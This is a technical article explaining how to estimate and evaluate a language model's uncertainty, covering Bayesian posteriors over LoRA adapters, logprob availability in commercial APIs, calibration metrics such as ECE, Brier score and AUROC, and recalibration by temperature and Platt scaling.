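# Estimating a language model's uncertainty: posteriors over weights and self-reported confidence

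## What is being estimated, and what access to the model allows

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It writes wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate how likely each answer is to be wrong, which they call uncertainty quantification. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) that two models can each answer 90% of questions correctly and still differ greatly in usefulness. If one model's confidence drops on the 10% it gets wrong, its users know which answers to check.

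Suppose someone asks a model which river runs through Kežmarok, a small town in northern Slovakia, and the model correctly answers "the Poprad". There are two broad ways to estimate the model's uncertainty about that answer. Someone with access to the model's weights can work out which other weights would have fitted the training data about as well, put the question to several of the resulting models, and measure how much they disagree. Someone who can only send prompts and read replies can ask the model how confident it is and get a reply like "85%".

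### From weights to token probabilities

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts. At each step of its output, the model uses its weights to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum.

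$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose each river's name is a single token, and the logits are 3 for Poprad, 2 for Hornád and 1 for Váh, with every other token's logit low enough to ignore. The exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 100 to every logit would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

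Most answers run to several tokens. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a question *x* is the product of its token probabilities, each computed from the question and the tokens already written:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\; p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

Here *y*₁ is the first token of the answer and *y*<sub>*T*</sub> the last.

Long answers are less probable simply because they are long, so researchers often compare answers of different lengths by taking the *T*-th root of each answer's probability, where *T* is its number of tokens. A three-token answer with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has a probability of 0.68, or 0.88 after that correction. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that an answer's probability is the only confidence signal a model has by construction; a user must elicit or interpret any other. Reading this probability still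 takes judgment, because the model may split it between "Poprad", "the Poprad" and "It's the Poprad River". The probability of any one wording then understates the total the model assigns to that river.

People usually fine-tune an existing large model rather than train one from scratch. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on a smaller set of examples, such as medical questions with their answers. Updating all the weights takes a lot of computation and memory, so people often train an adapter instead, usually with a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA keeps the original weights frozen. For a frozen weight matrix *W*, it trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and the model uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, so together they hold 65,536 numbers,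 under half a percent as many. This smaller size also helps with estimating uncertainty, because a probability distribution over the adapter alone is far easier to handle than one over the whole model.

### Missing knowledge and open questions

A model asked which river flows through Kežmarok might split its probability between Poprad, Hornád and Váh because the town's name appeared only a few times in its training data, and never next to a river. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and could be reduced by more data or a better model. Here, one encyclopedia entry would be enough to settle the answer. If the request were "Name a river in Slovakia", the model might split its probability over the same three names in the same proportions, but an encyclopedia wouldn't narrow the choice because all three are correct. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even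 with full knowledge because the question or the data leave several outcomes open.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend retrieval (letting the model look things up) or further training for epistemic uncertainty, and abstention for aleatoric uncertainty. Abstention seems too strong for the Slovak rivers question, where any of the three replies is acceptable. It is a better fit for "Who is the mayor?" when the user has named no town, though even then asking which town would usually be more helpful. The river case also shows that spread can mislead as a warning of error, because the model's most probable answer has a probability of only 67% but almost no chance of being wrong.

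In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey of methods for neural networks, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) stress that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling convention, not an intrinsic property of the data. The same variability can fall on either side, depending on the kind of model and the information it receives. In the mayor example, the uncertainty is aleatoric when the model receives only the question. If the prompt also names the user's town, any remaining uncertainty depends on whether the model has learned who the mayor is.

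### A probability distribution over weights

Ordinary training ends with a single set of weights. In the Bayesian treatment of neural networks, which David MacKay and Radford Neal developed in the 1990s, one asks instead how plausible every possible set of weights is in light of the training data. Bayes' rule gives the answer. Writing *w* for the weights and *D* for the data,

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}$$

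The weight posterior is the prior multiplied by the likelihood and divided by a constant. The prior, *p(w)*, is how plausible the weights were before any data came in. The likelihood, *p(D | w)*, is how probable those weights make the data. For a language model, it is the product of token probabilities from above, taken over the training text. The constant, *p(D)*, makes the posterior add up to one. Training data shifts plausibility toward weights that predict the text well and away from those that predict it badly. One set of weights drawn from the posterior is called a posterior sample, and it acts as one plausible model.

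To answer a question, the Bayesian averages the predictions of all possible weights, each counting in proportion to its plausibility. In practice that means averaging over some number *S* of posterior samples:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w_s)$$

With unlimited data the posterior would shrink towards a point and, according to Gillis and Trappenberg, epistemic uncertainty would vanish. But nobody can compute the posterior exactly except for the simplest networks, because *p(D)* requires a sum over every possible setting of the weights. All work with large models therefore relies on approximations.

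The invented probabilities below, for the answer "Poprad" from four posterior samples, illustrate the benefit of the extra work. The only alternative answer is "Hornád".

| Posterior sample | "Which river runs through Kežmarok?" | "Name a river in Slovakia" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The averages are identical. On the Kežmarok question (left column), each model is close to certain, but the models contradict one another. The training data therefore haven't determined which answer is right, and the uncertainty is mostly epistemic. On the open request (right column), every model gives the same even split, and more training data would barely change it, so the uncertainty is almost entirely aleatoric.

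Any one of the four models alone gives one set of logits for each question, and therefore one spread over the possible answers. That spread reflects total uncertainty. It widens both when the model lacks knowledge and when the question is open, and no calculation on those logits alone can separate the two. Finding the epistemic part requires varying the weights and comparing the resulting logits. Even as a measure of total uncertainty, the spread can mislead. A user with only sample 1 would see 95% for Poprad and no sign that equally plausible models favour the Hornád.

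### Three levels of access

Which of these quantities a user can compute depends on how much of the model the user can reach.

| Access | What the user gets | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The whole model, logits included | Approximating the weight posterior and comparing posterior samples, plus everything in the rows below |
| Token probabilities | The probability of each token in the reply, sometimes with those of a few alternatives | Measuring how probable an answer is under one fixed model, and roughly how widely that model's prediction spreads |
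| Text only | The reply | Asking for a stated confidence; repeating the question and counting how often the answers agree |

Models with downloadable weights offer all of this to anyone with the hardware to run them. But a trained network is only one point in the space of possible weights, and Gillis and Trappenberg observe that a single deterministic network has no posterior to sample. The user must build an approximate posterior around the trained weights or an adapter.

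Repeated replies vary because the software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. The weights stay the same from one reply to the next, so the replies are not posterior samples, though someone who sees only the text could easily mistake them for that. If ten replies all name the Poprad, they give some evidence of how much one model's answers vary, but they don't directly show what another plausible model would have answered.

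A user can also infer confidence from a model's behaviour, such as hedging or refusing to answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn against substituting one signal for another, because a model's token probabilities can match its accuracy well while its stated confidence matches it badly, or the reverse. They add that people and downstream software usually see only the text. Developers are also increasingly limited to the text.

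### What the commercial interfaces return

Developers use commercial models through an API, an interface that takes requests from their software. APIs that return token probabilities give them as logarithms, usually called "logprobs", so a probability of 0.67 appears as about −0.4. As of early December 2026, several of the leading models do not return logprobs.

For OpenAI's recent models, access to logprobs depends on reasoning, the intermediate working a model can write before its final answer. A setting called reasoning effort controls how much it writes. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the logprobs parameters from a request unless reasoning effort is `none`. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer `none`, so they belong in the text-only row. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms this for GPT-6 Astra in its 3 September entry. It adds that the model does not accept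 a custom temperature, so developers who want repeated replies must use the default amount of randomness. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept `none`, and OpenAI still lists the logprobs option in its API reference. The evidence is weaker for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), an entry in a third-party software directory, reports that the API rejects `none` for this model. If the GPT-6 rule carries over, GPT-6.2 Astra also returns only text.

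Contributors to the developer-forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* trace the restriction on logprobs to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The developer who opened the thread had been using logprobs to judge confidence in answers drawn from retrieved documents, and lost access to them when moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini. The loss may be smaller than it seems for reasoning models, because the probability of the final answer would be conditional on one particular chain of reasoning, which has usually settled on that answer by the time the model writes it. The probability would then be near 100%, even if a second chain might well have led to a different answer.

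Where OpenAI allows logprobs, developers should test them before building on them. In another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user tried four models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. All four returned the probability of the chosen token, but three failed with a server error when the user asked for two or more alternatives. According to a later post, GPT-5.4 worked but GPT-5.4 mini still failed. A developer in *GPT-5.1/5.2* got an empty list from GPT-5.1 whenever they also requested output in a fixed data format. Without the alternatives, a user can see how probable the chosen token was but not how the remaining probability was distributed.

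OpenAI's Decisions API, built on GPT-6 Luna and generally available since 22 October, handles only questions with a bounded set of answers (*Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API*, 2026). One of its answer types is an estimate of the probability that a condition is true. In an example from Willison's *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* (2026), the API returned a probability of 0.0 when asked whether a photograph with "two-pelicans" in its file name contained any mammals. Because the API returns one figure per question, its output cannot separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, and a probability of zero leaves no room for error unless it was rounded. The cloud-storage firm Box, in a statement in *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), describes sending lower-confidence cases to human reviewers. Its evaluation on 30 insurance certificates found the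 same accuracy as OpenAI's general-purpose interface at about five times the speed, but 30 cases are too few to establish whether the confidence figures can be trusted.

Google moved in the opposite direction, withdrawing logprobs from newer models within about a year of introducing them. Dong, in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (July 2025), introduced logprobs for the Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, with probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives. A developer later reported, in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, that requests to the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had worked until that day, then began to fail with a message that the models did not support the feature. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, found the same on two of Google's interfaces, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash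 still returned logprobs. A reply in that thread called the behaviour "WAI" (working as intended) and said that 3.X models no longer return logprobs. This is a forum post, which is weaker evidence than a reference page, but it agrees with the error message. For other vendors' models, including Anthropic's Claude, the API reference shows whether the response format has a logprobs field.

Vendors seldom publish the missing information in another form. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had included this comparison.

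## Scoring an uncertainty estimate against actual errors

Since vendors rarely report how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, users often have to measure it themselves. The procedure is the same for any kind of score. Users collect questions like those the model will face in use and record its answers. They grade each answer right or wrong without looking at the scores, then pair each answer with its score. They measure calibration (whether the scores match the accuracy) and ranking (whether right answers score higher than wrong ones) separately, because a score can do well on one and badly on the other. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that the standard calibration metrics require only a confidence and a correctness label for each answer, and that most benchmarks already provide both.

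Evaluators should decide in advance how to handle replies that contain no usable score. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) asked 13 language models to state the probability that another model's answer was correct. Up to 21% of one model's replies contained no readable number. Afrin and Shihab kept those replies and gave each a score of 0.5. Dropping them would have tested the model only on the cases where it followed instructions.

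### The measures

For *N* answers, let *c*<sub>*i*</sub> be the confidence in answer *i*, and let *y*<sub>*i*</sub> be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To compute it, sort the answers into *M* bins by confidence, for example 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. In each bin, take the difference between the share of right answers and the average confidence, then weight it by the number of answers in the bin, *n*<sub>*m*</sub>:

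$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and needs no bins. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) replaces the square with a logarithm:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2 \qquad \mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i \ln c_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-c_i)\bigr]$$

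Lower is better for all three. NLL penalizes confident errors far more heavily than the Brier score does, and a wrong answer with 100% confidence makes it infinite. Evaluators therefore cap confidence just below 100%, and the choice of cap can determine the result. Afrin and Shihab set the cap one in a million below 100%, so such an error has an NLL of 13.8. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, uses a probability floor of 10<sup>−15</sup>, which would make the NLL 34.5.

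Brier and NLL are proper scoring rules, which means that nobody can improve their expected score by reporting something other than the true probability. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and gets confidence *c*, its expected score is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

which is lowest when *c* equals *p*.

Ranking needs different measures. AUROC is the chance that a random right answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one, with half credit for ties:

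$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{right}} > s_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{right}} = s_{\text{wrong}})$$

Chance level is 0.5, and 1.0 means that every right answer scores above every wrong one.

The risk-coverage curve shows what a ranking is worth to an application that accepts the highest-scoring answers and sends the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of answers it accepts, and risk is the share of those that are wrong. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the usual summary, the area under this curve (AURC). Here *R*<sub>*k*</sub> is the error rate among the *k* highest-scoring answers:

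$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

A lower area is better, but a very accurate model gets a low area with almost any score. The area is therefore best for comparing several scores on the same set of answers. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) criticizes a closely related measure for this effect of accuracy.

### Ten answers, seven of them right

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right. The table compares three ways of scoring its answers.

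| Confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier | NLL | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on every answer | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 on every answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 on the right answers, 0.6 on the wrong ones | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.115 | 0.35 | 0.06 |

A constant confidence of 0.9 is 0.20 above the accuracy, so its ECE is 0.20. A constant 0.7 matches the accuracy exactly and has an ECE of zero, but it doesn't help a user find the three errors. In the bottom row, the right answers are underconfident by 0.1 and the wrong ones overconfident by 0.6, so the ECE is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25. This score has the worst ECE of the three, but it is the only one that separates the right answers from the wrong ones. An application that accepted only answers scored above 0.8 would accept 70% of them and make no mistakes.

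So a score can be useless despite a low ECE, or useful despite a high one. The Brier score and NLL rank the three more sensibly because they reward separation as well as calibration. But they don't show which of the two a score lacks, so an AUROC is worth reporting alongside them.

Real models produce the same pattern. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested eleven models by asking them to state their confidence on multiple-choice questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 3 12B got 89% right with an ECE of only 0.07. Its AUROC was 0.51, so its stated confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

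A good AUROC can mislead too. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each. A score based only on the difficulty of the question reached an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.01. But it gave the same confidence to every answer to a question, so it would be no use for choosing between a right answer and a wrong one.

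### Repairing the scale

If a model's answers are right only 70% of the time when its confidence is 90%, we can learn a correction from graded answers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) popularised the simplest such correction, temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number, *T*, before the softmax. With *T* = 2, the logits of 3, 2 and 1 for the three Slovak rivers become 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and the probability of "Poprad" falls from 67% to 51%. The order of the rivers stays the same, so the model's top answer does too. On one image classifier, temperature scaling cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

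The usual way to choose *T* is to minimise NLL on labelled examples that the model did not train on. This *T* is separate from the temperature setting that controls randomness in a model's replies, although the arithmetic is the same. If the logits are unavailable, one can raise each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescale the results to add up to one. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that this is equivalent to dividing the logits by *T*.

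For a single confidence *c*, such as a stated "90%", the correction works on the log-odds, logit(*c*) = ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)). The sigmoid function σ turns log-odds back into a probability. Platt scaling, an older method, adds a shift:

$$\text{temperature: } \hat c = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(c)}{T}\right) \qquad\quad \text{Platt: } \hat c = \sigma\bigl(a\operatorname{logit}(c) + b\bigr)$$

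In the ten-answer example, a temperature of about 2.6 turns the constant 0.9 into a constant 0.7. ECE drops to zero and AUROC stays at 0.5. The bottom row of the table is harder to repair. Any temperature leaves 0.6 above one half, and the one that minimises NLL, about 0.75, actually moves the wrong answers up to 0.63. Platt scaling with *a* = 4 and *b* = −5.2 gives 0.97 for the right answers and 0.03 for the wrong ones. (A real test would fit these numbers on one set of answers and compute the ECE on another.)

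Shen found this limit of temperature scaling in practice. Gemma 3 1B, which got about a quarter of the science questions right, had an ECE of 0.69. The best temperature reduced it only to 0.26, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.03. The model's AUROC was 0.52 before and after scaling with either method.

Neither method can improve how a single score ranks answers. Temperature scaling preserves the order of two confidences, and so does Platt scaling when *a* is positive. Every threshold on the new scale therefore accepts the same answers as some threshold on the old one. Shen and Afrin and Shihab both prove that such a map cannot change AUROC.

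Temperature scaling applied to a full set of logits, however, can change the order of confidence scores across questions, though not within a question, because the scaled top probability also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. Suppose the top answer to one question has a probability of 0.80 with a single alternative at 0.20, and the top answer to another has 0.85 with nine alternatives sharing the rest equally. At *T* = 2, the top probabilities become 0.67 and 0.44, so the two answers swap places.

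### Labels, and what happens when the questions change

Guo and colleagues fitted their corrections on 872 to 25,000 labelled examples. Shen used 200 per task, and after Platt scaling the ECE on new questions ranged from 0.015 to 0.116. Afrin and Shihab used only 16, and temperature scaling still lowered average ECE from 0.39 to 0.25, although their test sets of 24 answers make those figures noisy. A few hundred labels seems a reasonable target, and temperature scaling seems safer when there are fewer. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) argues that restricting Platt scaling to one parameter is usually unnecessary, but with 16 labels the one-parameter version did better.

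A very small labelled set may contain no examples that the model gets wrong. Mattei and Loureiro show that the best-fitting temperature is then zero, which sets the confidence in every answer to 100%. They suggest forbidding temperatures below 1, so that the correction can never raise confidence.

All these corrections rely on future questions resembling the labelled ones. They are fitted to how often answers with a given score were right on one set of questions, and that rate can differ on another set. For Qwen2.5-7B, Shen's best temperature was 0.97 on the science questions but 8.94 on TruthfulQA, a set designed around common misconceptions. The model's confidence stayed high while its accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

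Afrin and Shihab measured the harm done by applying a correction fitted on one task to another, using eight kinds of task from mathematics to summarisation. Transferred Platt scaling made the Brier score on the new task worse in 34% of cases. Temperature scaling fitted on 16 answers from the new task made it worse in 9%. The uncertainty ranges (18–48% and 0–24%) overlap because the hundreds of comparisons come from only eight models and eight tasks. A shortage of labels can't explain the difference, though, because the transferred corrections used 24 labels and those fitted on the new task used 16.

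Calibration can get worse on a new task even when accuracy stays the same. In an example from Afrin and Shihab, half of the answers are scored 0.25 and half 0.75. On the old task, these scores match the accuracy. On the new one, answers scored 0.75 are right a quarter of the time, and those scored 0.25 are right three quarters of the time. Overall accuracy is 50% on both tasks, but the calibration error rises from zero to one half, which only labels from the new task would reveal.

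Rescaling confidence scores also requires a new acceptance threshold. When Afrin and Shihab applied Platt scaling but kept accepting everything above 0.5, coverage fell from 74% to 37%, and the combined penalty for errors and abstentions rose.

### Scores that are not probabilities

Many uncertainty estimates are not probabilities of being right. In the Kežmarok example, the probabilities that the four posterior samples gave to "Poprad" have a variance of about 0.18. This doesn't mean an 18% chance of error, since the variance of a probability can't exceed 0.25. Entropy, which measures how widely probability spreads over the possible answers, has no fixed upper limit. Huang and colleagues recorded values above 100 for one kind of entropy in an experiment with GPT-3.5.

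Such scores can be used for AUROC or a risk-coverage curve once their sign is flipped, so that low uncertainty counts as high confidence. ECE, Brier score and NLL need a number between 0 and 1, so the evaluator must first use graded answers to fit a mapping from scores to probabilities. Platt scaling works here too, with the raw score in place of the log-odds.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) describes two more flexible mappings. One divides the scores into bins and uses the accuracy of each bin as the confidence, which can change the order of the answers. The other, isotonic regression, fits a curve that never goes down as the score goes up, so it doesn't reverse the order of any two answers. However, the standard version often gives neighbouring scores the same confidence. In Shen's experiments, it reduced an average of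 20 distinct confidence levels to about five. With any of these mappings, the ECE measures the calibration of the score and the mapping together.

### Errors in the scoring itself

Grading is the most serious source of error. If a grader flips a share *p* of the labels at random, then according to Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, AUROC shrinks towards 0.5:

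$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = (1-2p)\,\mathrm{AUROC} + p$$

If 10% of the correctness labels are flipped at random, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74 when the set has equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If 90% of the answers are right, half of those graded wrong are actually right, and the measured AUROC falls to about 0.65.

Random grading errors affect all methods alike. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) describes a worse problem, in which the grader and the uncertainty score share a bias. Some graders count the words an answer has in common with a reference answer, which favours short answers. The probability of a whole answer also favours short ones, so these graders make it look like a better uncertainty score than it is. Under this kind of grading, answer length alone was competitive with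 real uncertainty methods. It came last when language models did the grading, and those graders also agreed best with human labels on 450 answers. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend averaging the AUROC over several language-model graders, and report that using four roughly halved the spread in the results.

ECE depends on the choice of bins. If the bottom row of the ten-answer table went into a single wide bin, the average confidence would be 0.81 against an accuracy of 0.70, and the ECE would be 0.11 instead of 0.25. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) shows that wide bins let opposite errors cancel like this, while narrow bins contain too few answers. Noise also raises ECE. Ten answers, each with a perfectly calibrated confidence of 0.7, would have an average ECE of 0.11. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) notes that ECE estimates are less biased when bins hold equal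 numbers of answers than when they have equal widths.

Tied scores are common when models state their confidence, because they favour a few round numbers. In *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026), one score took only four distinct values. A program that breaks ties by file order can produce nonsense. If the file happened to list the seven right answers first, a constant 0.9 would appear to make no errors up to 70% coverage. That study shuffled the ties 200 times and averaged the results. *ShiftGuard* gives an exact formula for the same average. If *t* answers with *a* errors rank above a group of *g* tied answers with *b* errors, the expected risk after accepting *j* of the group is

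$$\frac{a + jb/g}{t + j}$$

Every measure here also needs a confidence interval. Seven right answers out of ten are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The bootstrap gives an interval for any of the measures by resampling the questions with replacement a few thousand times, recomputing the measure each time, and taking the middle 95% of the results. Answers to the same question should stay together in each resample, and two scores being compared should be computed on the same resamples.

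A threshold that must keep errors below a limit needs a stricter test. Even with no errors, it takes 29 accepted answers to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best raises that number further. Shen's method accounts for this. With a 10% limit, 200 labels were too few to approve any of the 22 combinations of model and task, even though one model later answered 92% of the test questions correctly.

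## Approximating a posterior over a language model's weights

Scoring an estimate based on the weight posterior first requires a workable approximation of that posterior. Even a simple approximation is far too large for a whole language model. A Gaussian, the usual choice, needs a mean for every weight and a covariance for every pair of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, the covariance matrix would have 7 billion rows and columns, and storing it at four bytes per number would take about 200 exabytes.

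Most researchers therefore keep the pretrained weights fixed and approximate the posterior over a LoRA adapter. A rank-8 adapter for Llama 2 7B has roughly 6 million weights (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023, *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*). A full covariance matrix for those weights would still take 144 terabytes, so every method below also restricts the shape of the distribution.

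There are reasons besides size to choose the adapter. Yang and colleagues argue that large pretrained models are already fairly well calibrated, but fine-tuning on a small dataset tends to make them overconfident. A small dataset also leaves many different adapters plausible, and a posterior describes that uncertainty.

But an adapter posterior covers only some of a model's possible errors. In *p(w | D)*, *w* is now the adapter and *D* is the fine-tuning data. Suppose a pretrained model assigns 99% probability to the wrong river for Kežmarok, and someone then fine-tunes it with an adapter on medical questions. Models with different sampled adapters could disagree widely on medicine and still all name the wrong river, because they share the same frozen weights.

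### Measuring curvature around a trained adapter

The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian to the peak of the posterior. Yang and colleagues apply it to adapters under the name Laplace-LoRA. They first train an adapter in the ordinary way, which gives one set of weights, *θ̂*. The prior on each weight is a Gaussian centred on zero with variance 1/*λ*, where *λ* is called the prior precision. A large *λ* makes weights far from zero implausible.

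Close to its peak, the logarithm of the posterior is roughly an upside-down parabola:

$$\log p(\theta \mid D) \approx \text{constant} - \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\hat\theta)^{\top} H\,(\theta-\hat\theta)$$

The matrix *H* describes the curvature in every direction. Exponentiating both sides gives a Gaussian centred on *θ̂* with covariance *H*<sup>−1</sup>, so the posterior is narrower in directions where the curvature is higher.

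Exact second derivatives are expensive, and some can have the wrong sign for a valid covariance. Yang and colleagues replace them with the Fisher information matrix, which needs only first derivatives:

$$F = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid x_n, \hat\theta)}\left[g\,g^{\top}\right], \qquad g = \nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x_n, \hat\theta)$$

The answers *y* in this formula come from the model's own predictions, not from the training labels. An overfitted adapter gives nearly every training answer a probability close to 100%, which makes the expected gradients small and the resulting Gaussian wide. This is how the method counteracts overconfidence. Adding the prior gives the covariance:

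$$\Sigma = (F + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

For a single weight with *λ* = 1, an *F* of 99 gives a variance of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If the training data provide no information about the weight, *F* is zero and the standard deviation is 1, as in the prior.

For a whole adapter, *F* is as unmanageable as the full covariance matrix. Laplace-LoRA treats the layers as independent of one another and uses a shortcut called Kronecker factoring within each:

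$$F_\ell \approx P_\ell \otimes Q_\ell$$

One factor summarises the inputs to layer *ℓ* and the other summarises the gradients at its outputs. The symbol ⊗ means that each entry of the first matrix multiplies the whole of the second, so two smaller matrices can represent a very large one. The adapter matrices *A* and *B* count as separate layers. In a model 4,096 numbers wide, each has one factor that is 8 by 8 at rank 8 and another that is 4,096 by 4,096, as large as the frozen weight matrix. Yang and colleagues keep only the leading directions of the large factor, ten in their worked case. They update these directions as each example comes in, so they never have to store the full factor in memory.

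To make a prediction, they approximate the logits *f* as a linear function of the adapter weights. *J* contains the derivative of each logit with respect to each weight:

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\hat\theta}(x) + J(\theta - \hat\theta) \quad\Rightarrow\quad f_\theta(x) \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(f_{\hat\theta}(x),\; J\Sigma J^{\top}\right)$$

A linear function of a Gaussian is Gaussian, so a Gaussian over millions of weights gives a Gaussian over a few logits. The last step is to draw many sets of logits from this distribution, apply softmax to each and average the probabilities. Suppose the only candidates are Poprad, with a logit of 3, and Hornád, with a logit of 1. The trained adapter alone gives Poprad 88%. If the difference between the two logits has a standard deviation of 2, averaging over many draws gives Poprad 78%. Yang and colleagues also tried formulas that skip the sampling, but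 these did worse, perhaps because they ignore the covariances between logits.

Fine-tuning doesn't change, and collecting the Fisher factors adds little computation. Most of the extra computation happens at prediction, which needs the derivatives in *J* for every new question. With four answer options, the covariance of the logits is a 4 by 4 matrix. If the model wrote free text from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the same matrix would have ten billion entries at every token. In this form the method suits multiple-choice questions, and Yang and colleagues use it for those and for true-or-false questions.

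Its main assumption is that a single Gaussian centered on the trained adapter describes the posterior well. The trained adapter may not be exactly at the posterior's peak, because Yang and colleagues trained with no weight decay (the usual counterpart of a Gaussian prior) and chose *λ* afterwards. Correlations between weights also seem to matter, since a version that kept only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix brought no consistent improvement.

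The prior precision has a large effect on the width of the Gaussian, and Laplace-LoRA can set it without a validation set. It chooses the *λ* that makes the training data most probable on average over the prior, a quantity called the model evidence. Under the Laplace approximation,

$$\log p(D) \approx \log p(D \mid \hat\theta) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\hat\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \log\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + f_i}$$

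where the *f*<sub>*i*</sub> are the curvatures of *F* along its principal directions. The middle term penalises a prior too narrow for the trained weights. The last term penalises one much wider than the posterior. A few steps of gradient ascent on *λ* find the balance. If the data determine the weights closely, the best prior variance is about the average squared weight, so adapter weights of typical size 0.05 lead to a prior standard deviation of about 0.05. With labelled examples to spare, one can instead choose the *λ* with the lowest negative log-likelihood on them. Yang and colleagues tried this too, holding back a fifth of the training set.

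### Learning the spread during training

Laplace-LoRA can only describe the surroundings of whatever adapter the training run happened to reach. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, consider this two-stage procedure suboptimal and learn the location and the spread together. Their method gives each entry of *A* its own mean *M*<sub>*ij*</sub> and standard deviation *Ω*<sub>*ij*</sub>:

$$A_{ij} = M_{ij} + \Omega_{ij}\,\varepsilon_{ij}, \qquad \varepsilon_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

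Training still adjusts *B*, but each of its entries remains a single number. LoRA starts with *B* at zero so that the adapter initially has no effect. If *B* were also random, its noise would multiply that of *A* and make early fine-tuning erratic, and averaging the noise away would take an impractical number of samples. Keeping *B* deterministic also halves the extra memory.

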